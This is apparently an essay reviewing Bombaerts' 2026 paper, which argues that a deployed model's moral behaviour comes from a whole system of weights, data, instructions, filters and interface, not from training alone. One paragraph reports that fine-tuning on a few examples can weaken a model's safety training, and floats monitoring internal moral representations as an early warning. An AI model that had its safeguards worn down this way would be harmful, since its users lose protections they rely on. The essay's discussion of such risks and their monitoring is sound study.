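*From Morality Installation in LLMs to LLMs in Morality-as-a-System* (Bombaerts, 2026) argues that the moral behaviour of a deployed model comes from seven interacting parts: the network, its training data, the alignment procedures, the standing instructions, the moderation filters, the processes that run during use and the user interface. Bombaerts rejects the assumption, which both sides of this dispute can easily make, that a model's values are settled by the time developers release it. He argues that most work on the subject treats morality as something that developers install during training, check with a benchmark and then expect to last.

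For example, the company could tell the business-plan reviewer to be upbeat, add a filter that removes discouraging language, or redesign the page to show only the first two sentences of each review, all without changing the model's weights. Any of these changes could keep the café owner from learning about her rent, and an audit of the model alone would miss the last two.

The weights may also change. Bombaerts cites evidence that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can weaken a model's safety training, and that even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken it somewhat. He suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that a model's internal representations of moral concepts may drift before its replies get worse, so monitoring them could give an early warning. This would require reliable ways to identify those representations, which researchers don't yet have.

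Bombaerts is persuasive about the product that customers use, but the model's own tendencies still matter. A hospital's rules affect what a doctor tells her patients, but it also matters whether she cares about telling them the truth, partly because that affects what she does in situations the rules don't cover. Bombaerts accepts that spreading morality across a system makes it harder to say who is responsible, but replies that responsibility is already spread across the many teams that build and run these systems.

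His view also suggests a limit to training a model on a constitution. The model learns to revise its replies to fit the document, but the process doesn't revise the document based on what happens when people use the model. Suppose the company found in its logs that frightened owners acted on a warning more often when a few kind words came before it. The company would then have a reason to change what it asks of the reviewer and to check that replies still include the warning.
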